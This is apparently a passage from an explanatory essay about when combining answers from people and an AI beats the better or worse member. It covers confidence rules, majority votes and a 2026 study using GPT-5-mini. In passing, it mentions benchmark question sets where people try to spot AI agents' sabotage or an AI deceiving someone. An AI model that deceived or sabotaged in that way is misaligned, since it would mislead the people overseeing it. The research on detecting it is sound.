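| | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Worse member | 82.6% | 25.2% |
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
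| Less confident member | 79.3% | 31.9% |

"Better" and "worse" refer to accuracy on the whole test, so the worse member can be slightly more accurate on one kind of question. On the questions most people got wrong, the rule was less accurate than both members, by a statistically significant margin. The rule therefore failed the worst-member standard in real judgments, although only on questions that Koriat selected because most people got them wrong.

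On these figures, the rule is more accurate than both members if such questions make up less than about a third of the test, and less accurate than both if they make up more than about 38%. If they made up half, the members would be right 54.5% and 53.9% of the time, and the more confident member's answer would be right only 52.9% of the time. Majority vote has the same weakness. A vote by all the participants would get every question in the first column right and every question in the second wrong, so it would be less accurate than the average participant if the second kind made up more than 40% of the test.

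Koriat argues that confidence follows how popular an answer is, not whether it is correct, because people draw on considerations that most of them share and feel surer when those considerations agree. For example, the more confident of two people is more likely to be right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, again found that taking the more confident member's answer beats the better member on questions most people get right and does worse on those most people get wrong.

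Following the less confident person would have been best on the misleading questions, but someone choosing the rule in advance wouldn't know which questions were misleading. Over any set of questions, the more and less confident answers together are the same as the two members' answers, so if one rule does better than the average member, the other does worse by the same amount.

Miscalibration might explain the failure, but misuse of advice can't, because Koriat's participants never met. They answered about a quarter of the misleading questions correctly but had to state a confidence of at least 50%, so they were all overconfident on those questions. They could still have been calibrated over a test that mixed misleading questions with others, as the doctors in the 32-patient hospital were, but rescaling confidence doesn't make it calibrated. We can't tell from the experiment how much of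 the loss would remain if the participants were calibrated.

A second answer from the same person helped less than an answer from someone else. When participants repeated the tests a week later, taking the more confident of each person's two answers raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over their average on the questions most people got right, compared with 3.3 points for two different people. One person's two answers had a correlation of 0.63, while two people's answers were almost uncorrelated.

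### Pairs of unequal ability

Koriat had started from an experiment in which the pairs did talk. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people which of two displays contained a patch of slightly higher contrast, and let them discuss their answers whenever they disagreed. They measured each person's sensitivity s, which is how steeply that person's answers shifted from one display to the other as the difference in contrast grew.

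Their best-fitting model assumes that partners can tell each other how confident they are on each trial, but not what they saw. Divide each person's evidence by its own random error, so that it has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of s times the difference in contrast. When two people disagree, the one with the stronger evidence in these units is more confident and prevails, which gives the same answer as adding their evidence. The sum has an average of s₁ + s₂ times the difference in contrast and a standard deviation of √2, so the pair's sensitivity is

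(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

This is always higher than the members' average sensitivity, (s₁ + s₂)/2, and so always higher than the worse member's. It is higher than the better member's only if the worse member has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, for instance, the pair reaches only 0.92, because the better member sometimes defers to the worse member's strong impressions, which are mostly noise.

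The results matched the model closely. Fifteen pairs of similar ability did better than their better member. Bahrami and colleagues then secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. Most pairs in which one partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity did worse than the better partner. Bahrami and colleagues did not compare pairs with the worse partner, but the line they fitted to the 44 measurements can be used to do so. On that line, the pair's sensitivity divided by the better partner's equals 0.74 plus 0.6 times the ratio of the worse partner's sensitivity to the better's. For every possible ratio, this puts the pair's sensitivity above the average of the two partners' and therefore above the worse partner's.

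In one further experiment, pairs who could see each other's choices but couldn't talk did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. In another, pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers still did better than their better member, so the gain came from telling each other how confident they were.

In the model, unequal pairs do worse than their better member even when both partners report their confidence accurately, so the rule itself causes the loss. If partners could also share what they saw and how reliable it was, their sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's. The experiment is weaker evidence against the rule, because nobody had told the participants about the noise. They may have been overconfident on the noisy trials, which would also have hurt the unequal pairs.

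### Knowing when you are wrong

An agent can be calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, like the locum who gives every patient the same forecast. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers measure this ability by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means that confidence is useless for telling them apart.

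They derive a formula for the accuracy of following whichever partner has the higher calibrated confidence. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and always equally sure. If the person is paired with an AI that is also right 70% of the time, but whose confidence separates right from wrong answers only 64% of the time, the pair's accuracy is 74%. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers 92% of the time, the pair's accuracy rises to 81%. The less accurate AI is the better partner because the rule mostly uses its answers when they are right.

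The calculation assumes that the person is right 70% of the time however confident the AI is. Under that assumption, the rule can't do worse than either partner, but in the 32-patient hospital, where it didn't hold, the same rule was less accurate than either doctor. Li and Steyvers tested their formula on image classifications by people and by 20 versions of five computer models, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual accuracies. They calibrated each partner on the same 200 images that they used to measure the pair's accuracy, which probably makes the combinations look better than they would on new images. The people worked alone and the analysis corrected their confidence, so misuse of advice and simple overconfidence don't affect the comparison.

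### Choosing between people and a language model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar rules on harder material. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents, puzzles and the detection of deception. More than 420 members of the public answered them, three to five per question. The language model GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common response was used as its answer.

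Xu and colleagues dropped one source on which the model was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate both sides' confidence and to choose thresholds, and tested three rules on the other 60%:

- One threshold. Follow the model if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise follow the people.
- Two thresholds. Follow the people only if their confidence is above one threshold and the model's is below another.
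- Threshold and comparison. Follow the people only if the model's confidence is below a threshold and no higher than theirs.

| | All 952 test questions | 122 questions where the model was least confident |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of those asked) | 49.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| One threshold | 69.2% | 40.2% |
| Two thresholds | 69.3% | 36.1% |
| Threshold and comparison | 69.3% | 41.8% |

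On the full test, all three rules beat the better member, but even the best rule did so by only about four questions in 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so it might easily be luck. No rule did worse than the worse of its two members, overall or on any single source. On the 122 questions that were hardest for the model, however, the rule with two thresholds got 44 right, while people got 43 and the model got 46, so the rule beat the worse member by one question and scored just below the two members' average.

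Much larger gains were possible. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the right side would have given an accuracy of about 78%. The model's confidence was somewhat informative, since its accuracy was far lower on the questions where it was least confident. But people were less accurate on those questions too, and a rule gains nothing by handing people a question they can't answer either. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

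These people hadn't seen the model's answers, so they couldn't have misused its advice. Calibration on separate questions had also removed much of the general overconfidence. The remaining problem is mainly a lack of information about when people would be right and the model wrong.

### Help that spoils the answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions where the model was least confident. In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

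Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance on the model. People rarely corrected the model's mistakes, but their accuracy on those questions didn't fall, so the figures don't show that the advice made them worse. Measuring how often advice leads people to abandon a right answer requires each person's answers from before and after they saw the advice.

In another version, the model split each question into smaller ones, passed those it was unsure about to people and assembled the final answer from the results. This raised accuracy on fact-finding, long documents and a set of very hard academic questions, and made little difference on puzzles. It failed badly on deception and on a set of difficult science questions. For conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone, the smaller questions covered the surface topic, such as gardening, and never deception. None of the 17 final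 answers on deception was right, while people working without help got nine right.

For the 12 science questions, whether the combination did worse than its worst member depends on the standard of comparison. People alone got six right and the model alone got four. After the model split up the questions, only one of the assembled answers was right. The three rules then combined these answers with the model's own and got one or two right. That is worse than either people or the model alone, so the combination fell below its worst member by the definition Vaccaro and colleagues use. Yet no rule did worse than the poorer of the two sets of answers it was given. The poor results came from how the model had split up the questions, before any rule was applied.

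### Majority votes

The answers people gave in the same study also show how majority vote compares with the average member. Individual answers were right 43.5% of the time and majority answers 49.9%. Voting helped on seven of the nine question sources and made no difference on another. On the ninth, which asked people to spot sabotage by AI agents, the majority was right on 27 of 64 questions and the average individual on 28.

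Language models, whose errors are more strongly correlated, have gained less from voting. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models, and on one dataset the majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was below the models' average accuracy. The vote would also have done worse than the least accurate model only if all three models scored above 68%. Miscalibration and misuse of advice can't explain the shortfall, because a majority vote ignores stated confidence and involves no advice.
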